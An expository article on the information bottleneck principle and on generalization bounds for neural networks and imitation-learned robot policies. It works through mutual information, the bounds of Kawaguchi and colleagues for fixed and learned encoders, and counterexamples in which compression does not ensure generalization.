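# The information bottleneck and generalization bounds for neural networks and learned policies

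## Mutual information, the bottleneck and the generalization gap

The information bottleneck is a principle from information theory, the mathematics of how much one variable reveals about another. Under this principle, a good summary of an input keeps whatever helps predict a chosen target and drops the rest. Since about 2015 researchers have applied it to neural networks, treating each inner layer as a summary of the network's input. Many of them hold that a network that compresses its input in this way will do better on inputs outside its training data. They cite both theorems and experiments, which do not always support the same conclusion, so the definitions need some care.

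### Encoders, representations and policies

A neural network computes its output in layers, each taking the previous layer's values as input. Let X be the network's input, such as a photograph, and Y the correct output, such as the name of the animal in it. A cut at some layer divides the network into an encoder, φ, made up of the layers before the cut, and a decoder, made up of the layers after it. The encoder outputs the representation, Z, which the decoder turns into the network's output. *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues, 2023) uses these names for a cut at any layer, even if the network wasn't designed in two parts, so a network has as many representations as layers.

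A deterministic encoder always gives the same Z for the same X, while a stochastic encoder adds random noise, so the same X may give a different Z each time.

Training adjusts the network to fit a training set S, a list of n examples with their correct outputs. Much of the theory depends on whether the encoder was trained on S. A fixed encoder is one chosen or trained without using S. A common example is a vision network trained on a large public image collection and then frozen. A learned encoder is one trained on S.

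Y can be an action as well as a category. A policy maps what an agent observes to what it does, so the observation is X and the action is Y. In *Generalization Capability for Imitation Learning*, Wang (2025) applies this to robot learning, where X combines camera images, a task description in words and the robot's current state, and Y is the robot's next action. Training a policy by supervised learning to copy an expert's recorded actions is called behaviour cloning. Mathematically, it is ordinary prediction with the expert's action as the correct output, so *Rethinking Latent Redundancy in Behavior Cloning* (2025) uses the bottleneck quantities from classifiers with the action in place of the label. Policies trained from reward fit less neatly, because nobody has recorded a correct action for each observation and a bottleneck needs some other target as Y.

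### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a variable A is the average uncertainty about its value, in bits:

H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a choice among 16 equally likely outcomes has 4 bits, and a foregone conclusion has none. The conditional entropy H(A|B) is the average uncertainty that remains about A once B is known. Mutual information is the difference between the two, as in the definitions that Simeone and Romano (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI*, tabulate:

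I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B)

The mutual information I(A;B) is the number of bits of information that B gives about A. It is symmetric in A and B, and it is zero exactly when they are independent. The conditional mutual information I(A;B|C) is the mutual information between A and B given the value of C, averaged over the values of C.

For a representation Z, I(X;Z) is the number of bits that Z carries about the input X. With a deterministic encoder and finitely many possible inputs, it equals H(Z), because X determines Z. The number of neurons in the layer hardly matters, since a layer of a thousand neurons that produces only two patterns carries at most one bit. I(X;Z) also doesn't measure how easily a decoder can use the representation. A one-to-one relabelling of the values of Z can make decoding harder, but it leaves I(X;Z) unchanged.

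I(X;Z) also depends on the whole distribution of inputs, which in practice nobody knows. This mutual information is hard to estimate for a large network, which is one reason researchers still dispute whether ordinary training compresses representations.

### The objective of 1999

*The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) starts from a problem in the theory of lossy compression. A transcript of speech has an entropy orders of magnitude below that of the recording, so nearly all of the signal can be discarded if only the words matter. Rate-distortion theory, the standard approach, gives the best compression for a tolerable level of distortion. But it first requires a distortion function, which specifies how bad each kind of error is, and nobody knows the right one for speech.

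Their way out was to name a second variable. If Y is the transcript, the relevant part of the recording is whatever informs about the transcript. If Y is the speaker's identity, other features of the same recording become relevant. The best encoder is then the one that minimises

I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y)

where the first term counts the bits kept about the input and the second the bits kept about the target. The number β sets the exchange rate between them. At β = 0 only the cost remains, and the best encoder sends every input to a single value. As β grows without limit, the encoder keeps ever finer detail. The objective is still in use: *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives it in the same form.

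The problem has a formal solution. The optimal encoder assigns input x to the value z with a probability proportional to

p(z) · exp(−β · KL[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|z)])

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. An input therefore tends to go to a value whose predictions about Y match its own, and two inputs with the same implications for Y receive the same treatment however different they look. The equation does not give the encoder outright, since p(y|z) itself depends on the encoder, but Tishby and colleagues derive an iterative procedure from it.

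The original method assumes that the joint distribution of X and Y is known. A footnote in the 1999 paper leaves the problem of obtaining a good enough sample to learning theory. The method therefore involves neither a training set nor new data, and provides no guarantee about performance on either.

In *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015) pointed out that each layer of a network receives input only from the layer before it, so later layers cannot recover information about Y that an earlier one loses. Each layer should therefore keep its information about Y and discard the rest. They added that estimates of information from a finite sample get worse as the representation takes more distinct values, and concluded that "compression is thus necessary for generalization". Kawaguchi and colleagues, whose own theorems favour the bottleneck, make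 the weaker claim that limiting the information in a representation is one way to control generalization, but not a necessary one.

### Which bits to remove

I(X;Z) lumps together bits that help with the prediction and bits that do not. Separating them takes the chain rule of mutual information, by which the information that a pair of variables gives about Z equals what the first gives plus what the second adds once the first is known. Apply it to the pair (X, Y) in both orders:

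I(X,Y;Z) = I(X;Z) + I(Y;Z|X)

I(X,Y;Z) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Z|Y)

The encoder computes Z from X alone (plus noise, if it is stochastic). For someone who already knows X, then, Z reveals nothing further about Y, and the term I(Y;Z|X) is zero. Setting the two lines equal leaves

I(X;Z) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Z|Y)

Federici, Dutta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Robust Representations via Multi-View Information Bottleneck*, call the first part predictive information and the second part superfluous information. The superfluous part is what Z reveals about the input once the correct output is known.

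Only the superfluous part, I(X;Z|Y), is worth removing. Federici and colleagues call a representation sufficient when it keeps all the input's information about the output, that is, when I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y). Sufficient representations therefore all have the same predictive part and differ only in the superfluous part. Kawaguchi and colleagues observe that I(X;Z|Y) can reach zero while Z keeps its information about the label, but I(X;Z) cannot.

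The same identity lets one rewrite the 1999 objective, as Fischer does in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck* (2020):

I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y) = I(X;Z|Y) − (β − 1) I(Z;Y)

This clarifies the role of β. The original first term adds 1 to the objective for every bit the encoder keeps, useful or not, and the second term subtracts β for each useful bit. When β is below 1, even a useful bit raises the objective, so an encoder that keeps nothing minimizes it.

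### A robot and sixteen scenes

Suppose a robot sees one of 16 equally likely scenes. An object lies on the left or the right, in front of one of 8 backgrounds, and the robot must reach towards the object. Here X is the scene, with an entropy of 4 bits: one for the side and three for the background. Y is the correct reach, left or right, with an entropy of 1 bit. These are the quantities for several encoders, in bits:

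| What Z keeps | Total, I(X;Z) | Predictive part | Superfluous part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| The side and one background bit | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| The side only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The side, flipped at random one time in ten | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 |
| One background bit only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first three encoders are all sufficient, and each step from one to the next removes only superfluous bits. Compressing below 1 bit removes information needed for the prediction. A low I(X;Z) alone doesn't make an encoder good, because the encoder that keeps one background bit has the same I(X;Z) as the one that keeps the side but is useless for the prediction.

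With β = 2, the objective is 2 for the encoder that keeps everything, 0 for the one that keeps the side and a background bit, and −1 for the one that keeps only the side, which is the lowest value possible. With β = 0.5, the encoder that keeps only the side scores 0.5, and the one that keeps nothing has the lowest value, 0.

### The generalization gap and its bounds

A loss measures how wrong an output is. The simplest loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. The training loss is the average over the n training examples. The expected loss is the average over the whole distribution those examples came from, which is the loss to expect on new data. The generalization gap is the expected loss minus the training loss. A network with no training errors and a 15% error rate on new inputs has a gap of 15 percentage points.

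If someone picks a predictor before seeing the data, its generalization gap is zero on average, because the training examples are then a fair sample of its performance. This no longer holds when the predictor is trained on those examples. Zhao (2026) explains in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a learning algorithm uses the same sample to choose the predictor and to evaluate it, so a guarantee has to hold for any predictor the algorithm might choose.

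A generalization bound guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, the gap is no larger than a stated quantity. With δ = 0.05, the inequality holds for at least 95% of training set draws. Other bounds, which Simeone and Romano treat separately, limit the average gap over all training sets but give no assurance about the particular training set in hand.

The simplest bound in Zhao's account covers a finite list of M possible classifiers. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier on the list has a gap of at most

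√( (ln 2M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

This bound applies to the robot if the encoder is fixed and the decoder may be any rule that assigns "left" or "right" to each value of Z. If Z distinguishes all 16 scenes, there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 such rules. If Z keeps only the side and one background bit, there are 16, and if it keeps only the side, there are 4. For 100 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the bounds on the gap are 27, 18 and 16 percentage points respectively. When Z distinguishes fewer inputs, there are fewer possible rules, so it is less likely that one of them fits the demonstrations by luck.

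For 5 demonstrations and the encoder that keeps everything, the same formula gives 122 percentage points. No error rate exceeds 100%, so the bound is vacuous, meaning true but uninformative. Classical bounds of this family grow with the number of parameters, and Zhao notes that they are often vacuous for modern networks too, which can have far more parameters than training examples and can fit even randomly assigned labels. This is why there is interest in bounds that depend on how much the representation retains. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes such bounds for both fixed and learned encoders. The bounds for learned encoders include an added term for how much the encoder itself depends on the training set.

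These guarantees also assume that new data come from the same distribution as the training data, so they don't apply when the robot faces a ninth background. An encoder that keeps only the side might still handle the new background well. That possibility is a large part of the bottleneck's appeal in robotics, but it needs separate support.

### Three different claims

"Compression helps generalization" can mean that compression lowers a bound, that it lowers the true gap, or that it lowers the loss on new data. The definition of the gap ties the last two together:

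loss on new data = training loss + generalization gap

The robot example shows how some of these claims can hold while others fail. Suppose the robot's decoder memorises, so that it repeats the demonstrated action for any value of Z that appeared in the demonstrations and picks an action at random for the others.

With 100 demonstrations, the chance that at least one of the 16 scenes is missing is under 3%, so the memorising decoder will almost certainly make no errors, in training or afterwards, with any of the three sufficient encoders. Compression lowers the bound on the generalization gap from 27 points to 16, while the true gap stays at zero. A theorem of this kind gives only an upper bound, and the gap may already be far below it before compression.

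With 5 demonstrations, compression lowers the error on new data. About 72% of new scenes are unfamiliar to the encoder that keeps everything, and half of the guesses on those scenes are wrong, so the error on new data averages 36%. It falls to 12% when the encoder keeps the side and one background bit, and to 1.6% when it keeps only the side. Discarding the other bits doesn't raise the training error, which is zero in all three cases, so the generalization gap and the error on new data fall together.

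If the encoder compresses further and keeps nothing, and the robot always reaches left, the robot fails on half of the demonstrations, on average, and on half of new scenes. Its gap averages zero, the smallest in the example, but its 50% error is worse than the 36% of the robot that memorised whole scenes. The noisy encoder in the table is a milder case. A decoder that treats its output as correct errs 10% of the time on both old and new scenes, again with an average gap of zero.

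The generalization gap can also widen while performance on new data improves. If longer training cuts a network's error from 20% to 0% on the training set and from 22% to 15% on new data, the gap grows from 2 percentage points to 15.

Real networks rarely have a single bit like "side" that holds just the useful information, and a penalty on I(X;Z) tends to reduce useful and useless information together. Wang, who argues in favour of compressing robot policies, warns that applying the bottleneck often raises the training loss, and that a smaller generalization gap does not by itself make a robot perform well. In behaviour cloning, the loss measures disagreement with the expert's recorded actions rather than success at the task. A robot can differ slightly from the expert while grasping a cup and drop it, or differ a great deal by going round an obstacle on the other side and still finish the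 job.

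## Bounds for an encoder fixed before training

The simplest case to analyse is one where the encoder is fixed and training adjusts only the decoder, as in robot policies that use a frozen vision network. The theorems for this case assume that the training examples fairly represent how often the encoder produces each value of Z. Training the encoder on the same examples breaks this assumption.

### Estimating information from a sample

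The first finite-sample results on the bottleneck concerned something other than the generalization gap. People who lacked the joint distribution that the 1999 method requires used the frequencies in their sample instead. Shamir, Sabato and Tishby (2010), in *Learning and generalization with the information bottleneck*, worked out how large an error this can cause. Let Î(Z;Y) be the mutual information computed from the frequencies in n examples, K the number of values that Z can take, and |Y| the number of classes. For an encoder fixed in advance, they proved that with probability at least 1 − δ

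|I(Z;Y) − Î(Z;Y)| ≤ (3K + 2) · log n · √( ln(4/δ) / 2n ) + ((|Y| + 1)(K + 1) − 4) / n

Replacing one example changes any frequency by at most 1/n, so it changes each entropy in the formula only slightly. A quantity that no single example can change much stays close to its average, which gives the first term. The second term accounts for the bias of entropy estimates from small samples.

This bound does not depend on the number of possible inputs, |X|, which could even be infinite. A coarse enough summary therefore allows a reliable estimate from a sample far too small to reveal the joint distribution of X and Y. However, the bound's constants are large. For the robot whose encoder keeps only the side, K and |Y| are both 2. With 100 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the bound on the error is nearly 8 bits, for a quantity that cannot exceed 1 bit.

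If the same sample is also used to choose the encoder, the bound grows with √(K|X|), so it depends on |X| again. Shamir and colleagues also proved a version in which the error grows with √(K · I(X;Z)), and used it to argue for treating I(X;Z) as a penalty on complexity. But the constants in that version depend on the distribution of inputs, and the proof divides by the probability of the rarest input.

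This constant makes the theorem unhelpful for images. Hafez-Kolahi, Kasaei and Soleymani-Baghshah (2019) point out in *Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?* that the constant is at least 1 divided by the probability of the rarest input, and therefore at least |X|, and that the sample size must grow with its square. If only a billion different photographs could ever occur, all equally likely, the theorem would require more than 10¹⁸ examples. By then the learner would have seen every photograph many times, so the guarantee would not help with unfamiliar ones.

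To connect information to classification errors, Shamir and colleagues justify I(Z;Y) as a measure of performance mainly for document classification, where each document is a large sample of words from its topic. The chance of confusing two topics falls exponentially with the number of words, at a rate that depends on how much the topics differ in how their words are distributed over the values of Z. If the topics are evenly spread and Z keeps only a fraction α of the relevant information, a document 1/α times as long makes up for the loss. A single photograph with a single label does not provide repeated samples like these, and they left the general case for later work.

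### From many values to few

Tishby and Zaslavsky based their claim that compression is necessary on these results. They quoted errors that scale as K|Y|/√n for I(Z;Y) and as K/√n for I(X;Z), where K is the number of values Z can take. They then replaced K with 2^I(X;Z), the effective number of values.

On this account, a layer's measured information about Y can be misleading. The measured value tends to be higher for a layer that keeps more of the input, but its worst-case error doubles with every extra bit kept. With 50,000 examples and all constants set to one, 2^I(X;Z)/√n reaches 1 at about 8 bits. The raw input contains far more than 8 bits, so its worst-case guarantee is useless, even though no later layer can contain more information about Y. Hidden layers must therefore compress the input until the worst-case error is tolerable, and the best level of compression depends on the sample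 size.

The argument has weak points. Shamir and colleagues proved bounds that do not depend on |X| for an encoder chosen in advance, but the layers of a trained network depend on the sample. A growing upper bound also does not show that the error grows. Finally, replacing K with 2^I(X;Z) is a heuristic, because a variable can take very many values while carrying very little information.

Shwartz-Ziv, Painsky and Tishby applied the same heuristic directly to the generalization gap in an unpublished paper of 2019, which Shwartz-Ziv (2021) reprinted in the doctoral thesis *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*. Kawaguchi and colleagues state the result as a conjecture. With I short for I(X;Z), it reads

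gap ≤ √( (2^I + ln(2/δ)) / 2n )

The argument applies the bound for a finite list of classifiers to the possible decoders, as in the robot example. With 2^I effective values of Z and two labels, there are 2^(2^I) decoders. The bound contains the logarithm of that number, which is proportional to 2^I. Removing one bit from Z halves the number of effective values, and therefore the number of examples needed for the same guarantee. Shwartz-Ziv describes M bits of compression as equivalent to multiplying the number of training examples by 2^M.

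When the values of Z are equally likely and there are two classes, as with the robot's sixteen scenes, K equals 2^I exactly and the conjecture follows directly from the finite-list bound. The difficult case is when the values of Z have unequal probabilities.

### Rare values

Information theory has a standard argument for treating a non-uniform distribution as uniform. Suppose X consists of many independent parts, as an image roughly does when divided into patches. As the number of parts grows, nearly all the probability falls on a "typical set" of about 2^H(X) inputs, each with probability near 2^−H(X). If this approximation holds, we can ignore inputs outside the set.

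Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues show why the argument fails here. It holds in the limit of infinitely many parts, but H(X) usually becomes infinite in that limit too, which makes the conjectured bound useless. The bound is informative only if H(X) is at most about log₂ n, which they put at 30 bits for almost any existing data set, and adding parts at a fixed entropy does not help.

Their example is a string of 2³⁰ independent bits, each equal to 1 with probability 2⁻³⁰. Its entropy is about 31 bits. A typical string should contain exactly one 1, but only 37% of sampled strings do. Another 37% contain none, and the remaining 26% contain two or more, which makes each of those strings far less probable than a typical one.

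Their own theorem replaces the typical set with a set of sufficiently probable values, which always exists. The theorem concerns an input with entropy H and two classes, but when the encoder is fixed, one can treat Z as the input. Entropy is the average of log₂(1/p), where p is the probability of the value that occurs. Since log₂(1/p) is never negative, it exceeds H/ε with probability at most ε. The values with p ≥ 2^(−H/ε) therefore have total probability at least 1 − ε, and there are at most 2^(H/ε) of them. Two classifiers that agree on all these values have error rates within ε of each other. If we ignore differences in error rate of up to ε, the learner therefore has about 2^(2^(H/ε)) classifiers to choose from.

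Applying the finite-list bound to these, and splitting the permitted error among the steps of the proof, gives a sufficient number of examples for a gap below ε:

n ≥ ( 2^(6H/ε) + log(1/δ) ) / ε²

This confirms that lower entropy reduces the requirement exponentially. But the exponent also contains 1/ε, which the conjecture lacks. At H = 2 bits and ε = 0.1, the first term alone is 2¹²⁰.

Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues argue that a better proof could not remove the 1/ε. They give a family of distributions that, by their account, no algorithm can learn to within ε from fewer than 2^((H−1)/ε) examples. For two bits of entropy and an ε of 1%, that is 2¹⁰⁰ examples. Such a distribution puts a probability of 1 − ε on one common value and spreads the rest evenly over a huge number of rare values, which can number about 2¹⁹² in this example. A sample of any feasible size misses nearly all the rare values,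 and without some assumption about how labels relate to inputs, it gives no information about the labels of the values it misses.

A learner that knows only the common value and guesses on the rest is wrong about 0.5% of the time, and one that gets every unseen value wrong has a gap of 1%. The enormous sample size is therefore needed only to remove the last percentage point of uncertainty.

The low entropy comes from averaging. An efficient code can give the common value a very short codeword and each rare value one of about 200 bits, and still use only a few bits per value on average. That suits someone transmitting a long series of values, for whom the total length matters, but a learner has to get each rare value right separately. Assuming that X consists of many independent parts doesn't help much, because the bound on the probability of exceeding H/ε only falls from ε to about 1 − e^(−ε),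 which is nearly the same for small ε.

A milder version of the distribution also disproves the conjecture as written. In this version, one value of Z has probability 0.9 and 40,000 others share the remaining 0.1 equally, so the entropy is 2 bits. Each rare value has a fixed label chosen by a coin toss, and a memorising decoder is trained on 50,000 examples. About 88% of the rare values never appear in training, and the decoder guesses wrongly on half of those. It makes no training errors but is wrong on 4.4% of new examples, a gap of 4.4 percentage points, while the conjecture allows only 0.9 percentage points at δ = 0.05. Because the encoder is fixed before training, its overfitting cannot be the cause.

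### Counting cells instead of decoders

Kawaguchi and colleagues proved a different bound for the same setting, their Theorem 1. Ignoring logarithmic factors, and for large n, it has the form

gap ≲ √( (I(X;Z|Y) + 1) / n )

The information now enters the bound linearly instead of exponentially, and only the superfluous part is included. With ten equally common classes, a sufficient representation carries 3.3 bits about the label, which no longer add to the bound.

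The proof divides the possible outcomes into cells, one for each combination of a value z and a class y. The decoder gives the same output for every example in a cell, so its loss there is a single number. The gap is then exactly

gap = Σ over cells of loss × (true probability of the cell − its share of the training set)

Only the losses depend on the decoder. If the training set represents every cell in about the right proportion, the gap will be small, whatever the decoder learned from that training set.

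Next, the proof sets aside the rare cells. Kawaguchi and colleagues suppose that a class y and m further variables, such as lighting or background, determine each input. They call these nuisance variables. They measure the sensitivity c of the encoder as the most that log₂ p(z|y) can change when one nuisance variable changes. If the variables are independent and each has limited influence, log₂(1/p(z|y)) rarely rises far above its average, the entropy of Z within the class. For any positive number γ, the probability that it does so by more than

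G₂ = c · √( m ln(√n/γ) / 2 )

is at most γ/√n. The remaining values form the typical set. Unlike the usual argument, this one keeps explicit track of the allowance G₂ for a finite input, and the cells outside the set add only a term of order 1/√n to the bound.

Each typical value in a class has probability at least 2^−(H+G₂), where H is the entropy of Z within that class. Probabilities cannot sum to more than 1, so the class has at most 2^(H+G₂) typical values. For a deterministic encoder, the average of H over the classes is I(X;Z|Y).

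Finally, the proof compares each cell's probability with its share of the training set. With probability at least 1 − δ, a single cell's probability p exceeds its share by at most √(2p ln(1/δ)/n). To make this hold for all the typical cells at once, the proof divides δ by the number of typical cells, which adds the logarithm of that number under the root. There are about 2^I typical cells, so this logarithm is roughly proportional to I. The older argument took the logarithm of the number of decoders, 2^(2^I), which is proportional to 2^I.

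Putting the pieces together for a deterministic encoder gives

gap ≤ G₃ · √( ((I(X;Z|Y) + G₂) ln 2 + ln(2|Y|/δ)) / n ) + G₁/√n

where G₃ comes from adding up the cells and G₁ from the cells outside the typical set.

The conjectured bound grows much faster with the number of bits than the leading term of Theorem 1. With n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, going from 10 to 20 bits raises the conjectured bound from about 0.10 to 3.2, a factor of 32, and the second figure is vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1. If G₃ is set to one and the additive terms are dropped, the same change raises the leading term of Theorem 1 from about 0.012 to 0.017, a factor of 1.4.

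The theorem assumes finitely many possible inputs, as on any digital computer. For continuous inputs and a deterministic encoder, I(X;Z|Y) can be infinite. In that case, Kawaguchi and colleagues round Z to a finite set of bins, compute the information from the rounded values, and add twice the largest change in loss that rounding can cause. Coarser bins lower the information but raise the added term, so one cannot shrink the bound at will by choosing the bins.

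### What the constants contain

Kawaguchi and colleagues describe G₁, G₂ and G₃ as constant up to logarithmic factors as n grows. All three still depend on the encoder, the decoder and the distribution of the data, and the paper's appendix gives their formulas.

G₁ is the least problematic. If the loss is always 0 or 1 and there are no training errors, G₁ is at most γ. A smaller γ reduces G₁ but enlarges the typical set.

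G₂ can be larger than I(X;Z|Y), the mutual information it is added to. With 1,000 nuisance variables, each able to change log₂ p(z|y) by one bit, and with γ = 1 and n = 50,000, G₂ is about 52 bits. For a stochastic encoder, G₂ also includes the entropy of the noise, H(Z|X,Y). The sum of H(Z|X,Y) and I(X;Z|Y) is H(Z|Y), the total entropy of Z within a class. Noise in the encoder may lower I(X;Z|Y), but it lowers the sum only if it also lowers H(Z|Y).

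The multiplier G₃ matters most. It is the largest value, over the classes y, of

Σ over typical values z of loss(z, y) × √( 2|Y| · p(z|y) )

Suppose a class has 2^I equally likely values of Z and the decoder is wrong on a fixed share of them. The sum then has 2^I square roots, each proportional to 2^(−I/2), so it is proportional to 2^(I/2). Multiplying it by √(I/n) brings back the conjecture's exponential growth, with an extra factor of √I.

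Kawaguchi and colleagues prove that G₃ stays below a fixed number if the product of squared loss and probability, ranked from largest to smallest, falls at least exponentially. This number does not depend on how many values Z could take, but it does depend on how quickly the product falls, and a slow fall over many values still makes G₃ large. The square roots of a set of probabilities with entropy H sum to at least 2^(H/2). If the loss is about equally large on every value, G₃ therefore grows exponentially with H, whatever the shape of the distribution. To avoid this growth, the decoder has to be right on most of the values.

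Three cases show how much this matters. Each has a memorising decoder, 50,000 examples, two classes and δ = 0.05. In the first two, all values are equally likely and half of them belong to each class. The third uses the distribution with 40,000 rare values. The figures for Theorem 1 include only its leading term, and the additive terms would raise them.

| Values of Z | I(X;Z\|Y), bits | True gap | Conjecture | Theorem 1 with G₃ = 1 | Actual G₃ | Theorem 1 with actual G₃ |
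|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2¹¹, equally likely | 10 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.012 | 0 | 0 |
| 2²¹, equally likely | 20 | 0.49 | 4.6 | 0.017 | about 1,000 | 17 |
| One common, 40,000 rare | 1.7 | 0.044 | 0.009 | 0.005 | about 125 | 0.6 |

In the first case, every value appears in training about 24 times, the decoder learns them all, and G₃ vanishes. In the second, 98% of the values never appear, and the decoder does little better than chance on new data. The true gap is then far larger than 0.017, so 0.017 cannot be a valid bound. Using the actual G₃ makes the bound valid but vacuous. The conjecture itself fails only in the third case.

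One cannot calculate G₃ from the training data alone, because it contains the decoder's losses on all typical values of Z, including those absent from the training set. The linear growth holds when the decoder is already right on nearly all the values it has not seen. It may be right on them because similar values of Z tend to have the same label, but the amount of information in Z does not ensure this.

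This dependence on the distribution is also why the theorem is consistent with the lower bound of 2¹⁰⁰ examples. Theorem 1 applies to one fixed distribution as n increases. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues fix the entropy and the permitted error, then look for a distribution that makes learning hard. In their example with two bits of entropy and 1% of the probability on rare values, the less common class contains about 2¹⁹¹ equally likely values of Z. A decoder that guesses on unseen values has a G₃ of about 2⁹⁶. The bound of Theorem 1 still falls as 1/√n, but it stays above 100% until n reaches roughly 2¹⁹¹.

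## Bounds for an encoder trained on the same data

Most networks learn the encoder and decoder together from the same examples. The proofs for a fixed encoder do not cover this case, and their conclusion fails too, because a trained encoder can overfit badly while its output carries hardly any information.

### An encoder that memorises labels

Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues show this with an encoder that memorises the correct label of each training input and outputs it. Suppose the training set has 1,000 inputs from a very large collection, and a fair coin decides each label, 0 or 1. The trained encoder outputs 1 for the training inputs labelled 1 and 0 for every other input. The decoder outputs Z unchanged. The network makes no training errors, but it outputs 0 for almost every newly drawn input and is wrong half the time, so the gap between training and test error is 50 percentage points.

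Z has only two values, so I(X;Z) is at most 1 bit. With 1 bit, 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound on the gap conjectured by Shwartz-Ziv, Painsky and Tishby is only 0.053. Theorem 1 would do no better if applied here. Nearly all new inputs give the same Z, so Z has almost no superfluous information and the theorem's leading term is close to zero.

The proof of Theorem 1 relies on each cell, meaning a pair of a Z value and a class, containing a share of the training set close to its true probability. In this example, the network errs only in the cell where Z is 0 and the label is 1, which has a true probability of one half but contains no training examples. With a fixed encoder, this would happen with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Here it happens every time, because training moves every training example labelled 1 out of the cell.

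The same problem can arise without random labels. In the original example a perfect rule exists, so a good encoder could output the correct class for every input. On a balanced training set, the good encoder and the memorising one both keep 1 bit about the input and 1 bit about the label. With β = 2, both score −1 on the bottleneck objective, the lowest possible value. On the true distribution the good encoder still scores −1, while the memorising encoder scores about 0. Minimising the objective using training frequencies therefore does not favour the good encoder.

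The theorem of Shamir and colleagues for learned encoders needs a great many examples, and according to Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues, a better proof could not change this. If the encoder can be any function with two values, it can reproduce any labelling of any set of distinct inputs, however large. Without some restriction on the encoder or the distribution, a guarantee can therefore hold only once the training set has covered nearly all possible inputs.

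They suggest that training the encoder without labels might avoid this problem. That rules out the encoder above, but it still allows one that gives each of the 1,000 training inputs its own value of Z and all other inputs one shared value. This encoder needs no labels, and a decoder trained afterwards can memorise the label for each value. I(X;Z) is again close to zero on new inputs, and the gap is again 50 points. This time, however, the problem can be detected on the training inputs, where Z carries about 10 bits. The conjectured bound for 10 bits is 0.71, well above the true gap.

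### Adding the encoder's information

Kawaguchi and colleagues account for overfitting by the encoder with a second quantity, the encoder information I(φ;S), which is the number of bits that the trained encoder carries about the training set S. It is defined over many possible training sets, with an encoder trained on each, whereas I(X;Z|Y) holds the trained encoder fixed and measures how much Z reveals about a new input given its label. If training produces the same encoder whatever the sample, I(φ;S) is zero.

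Their Theorem 2 adds the two quantities. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, it has the form

gap ≲ min over layers of √( (I(X;Z|Y) + I(φ;S)) / n )

where Z and φ are the representation and encoder at the layer in question. The full bound for one of L layers before the output is

gap ≤ G₃ · √( ((I(X;Z|Y) + I(φ;S) + G₂ + G₄) ln 2 + ln(4|Y|L/δ)) / n ) + G₁/√n

G₂ and G₃ are the same as in Theorem 1. G₄ is new and comes from the first step of the proof. G₁ now also grows with the square root of I(φ;S), unless the network makes no training errors.

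The proof begins by listing the encoders that training is likely to produce. Over all possible training sets, the trained encoder has a probability distribution with entropy H(φ). The list contains every encoder with probability at least 2^−(H(φ)+ε), so, as with the typical values of Z, it has at most 2^(H(φ)+ε) members. Here ε is chosen so that training produces an encoder outside the list with probability at most δ. The ε required depends on how unevenly the probability is spread over encoders.

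The entropy H(φ) equals I(φ;S) + H(φ|S). The term H(φ|S) measures the randomness of training. If training is deterministic, H(φ|S) is zero and the list has about 2^I(φ;S) members. G₄ is the sum of the allowance and H(φ|S).

The list depends on the data distribution and the training method, but not on the particular training set. Each encoder on it therefore counts as fixed in advance, and Theorem 1 applies to each separately. The proof uses a union bound to make all these guarantees hold at once, since the probability that at least one fails is no more than the sum of their individual failure probabilities. Each guarantee gets an equal share of the permitted failure probability δ, which adds the logarithm of the number of encoders under the root. That logarithm is proportional to I(φ;S). Theorem 1 already contains the logarithm of the number of typical cells, which is roughly proportional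 to I(X;Z|Y), so the two quantities add. The trained encoder is almost certainly on the list, so the guarantee covers it.

The bound from Kawaguchi and colleagues uses the superfluous information, I(X;Z|Y), of the encoder that training produced. A simpler proof would have replaced this quantity with its largest value over all possible encoders.

### What the memorising encoder costs

Anyone who knows the 1,000 training inputs can read all their labels off the memorising encoder. These labels are independent coin tosses, so I(φ;S) is at least 1,000 bits. With 1,000 bits and 1,000 examples, the main factor is

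√( 1,000 · ln 2 / 1,000 ) ≈ 0.83

This is above the true gap of 0.5, so there is no longer a contradiction. The constants raise the bound further. G₃ is 2 for this encoder, which increases the leading term to about 1.7.

The true value of I(φ;S) is also higher than 1,000 bits, because the encoder reveals which inputs it has memorised as well as their labels. If there are a billion equally likely inputs, about 500 of them give an output of 1, and specifying which ones takes about 11,200 bits. The main factor is then 2.8 even before multiplying by G₃. Theorem 2 is consistent with the example only because it gives no useful guarantee there.

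More data would not help, because with 50,000 random labels the same kind of encoder would carry at least 50,000 bits, and the main factor would still be at least 0.83. The bound shrinks as the training set grows only if the encoder information grows more slowly than the number of examples.

The encoder information I(φ;S) must also be small in absolute terms. If G₃ is 1 and we ignore the additive terms, I(X;Z|Y) and I(φ;S) must total less than about 720 bits to guarantee a gap below 10 percentage points from 50,000 examples. An encoder with a million 32-bit weights can store 32 million bits. Training might store far less, but the theorem gives no way to calculate how much. Yang and colleagues have since bounded the encoder information by a description length.

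### The trade-off over depth

Theorem 2 holds for every layer at once, so the guarantee is the smallest of the layers' bounds. Considering several layers loosens the bound only slightly, because their number enters it only through a logarithm.

When Z is the input itself, the encoder does nothing and carries no information about the training set S, but I(X;Z|Y) is as large as it can be. With deterministic layers, I(X;Z|Y) can only stay the same or fall with depth, because each layer computes its values from those of the layer before. The information in the encoder's weights about S can only stay the same or rise, because the weights up to a given layer include all the weights up to any earlier one. When Kawaguchi and colleagues estimated both quantities in image classifiers, the average I(X;Z|Y) fell with depth and the average information about S rose.

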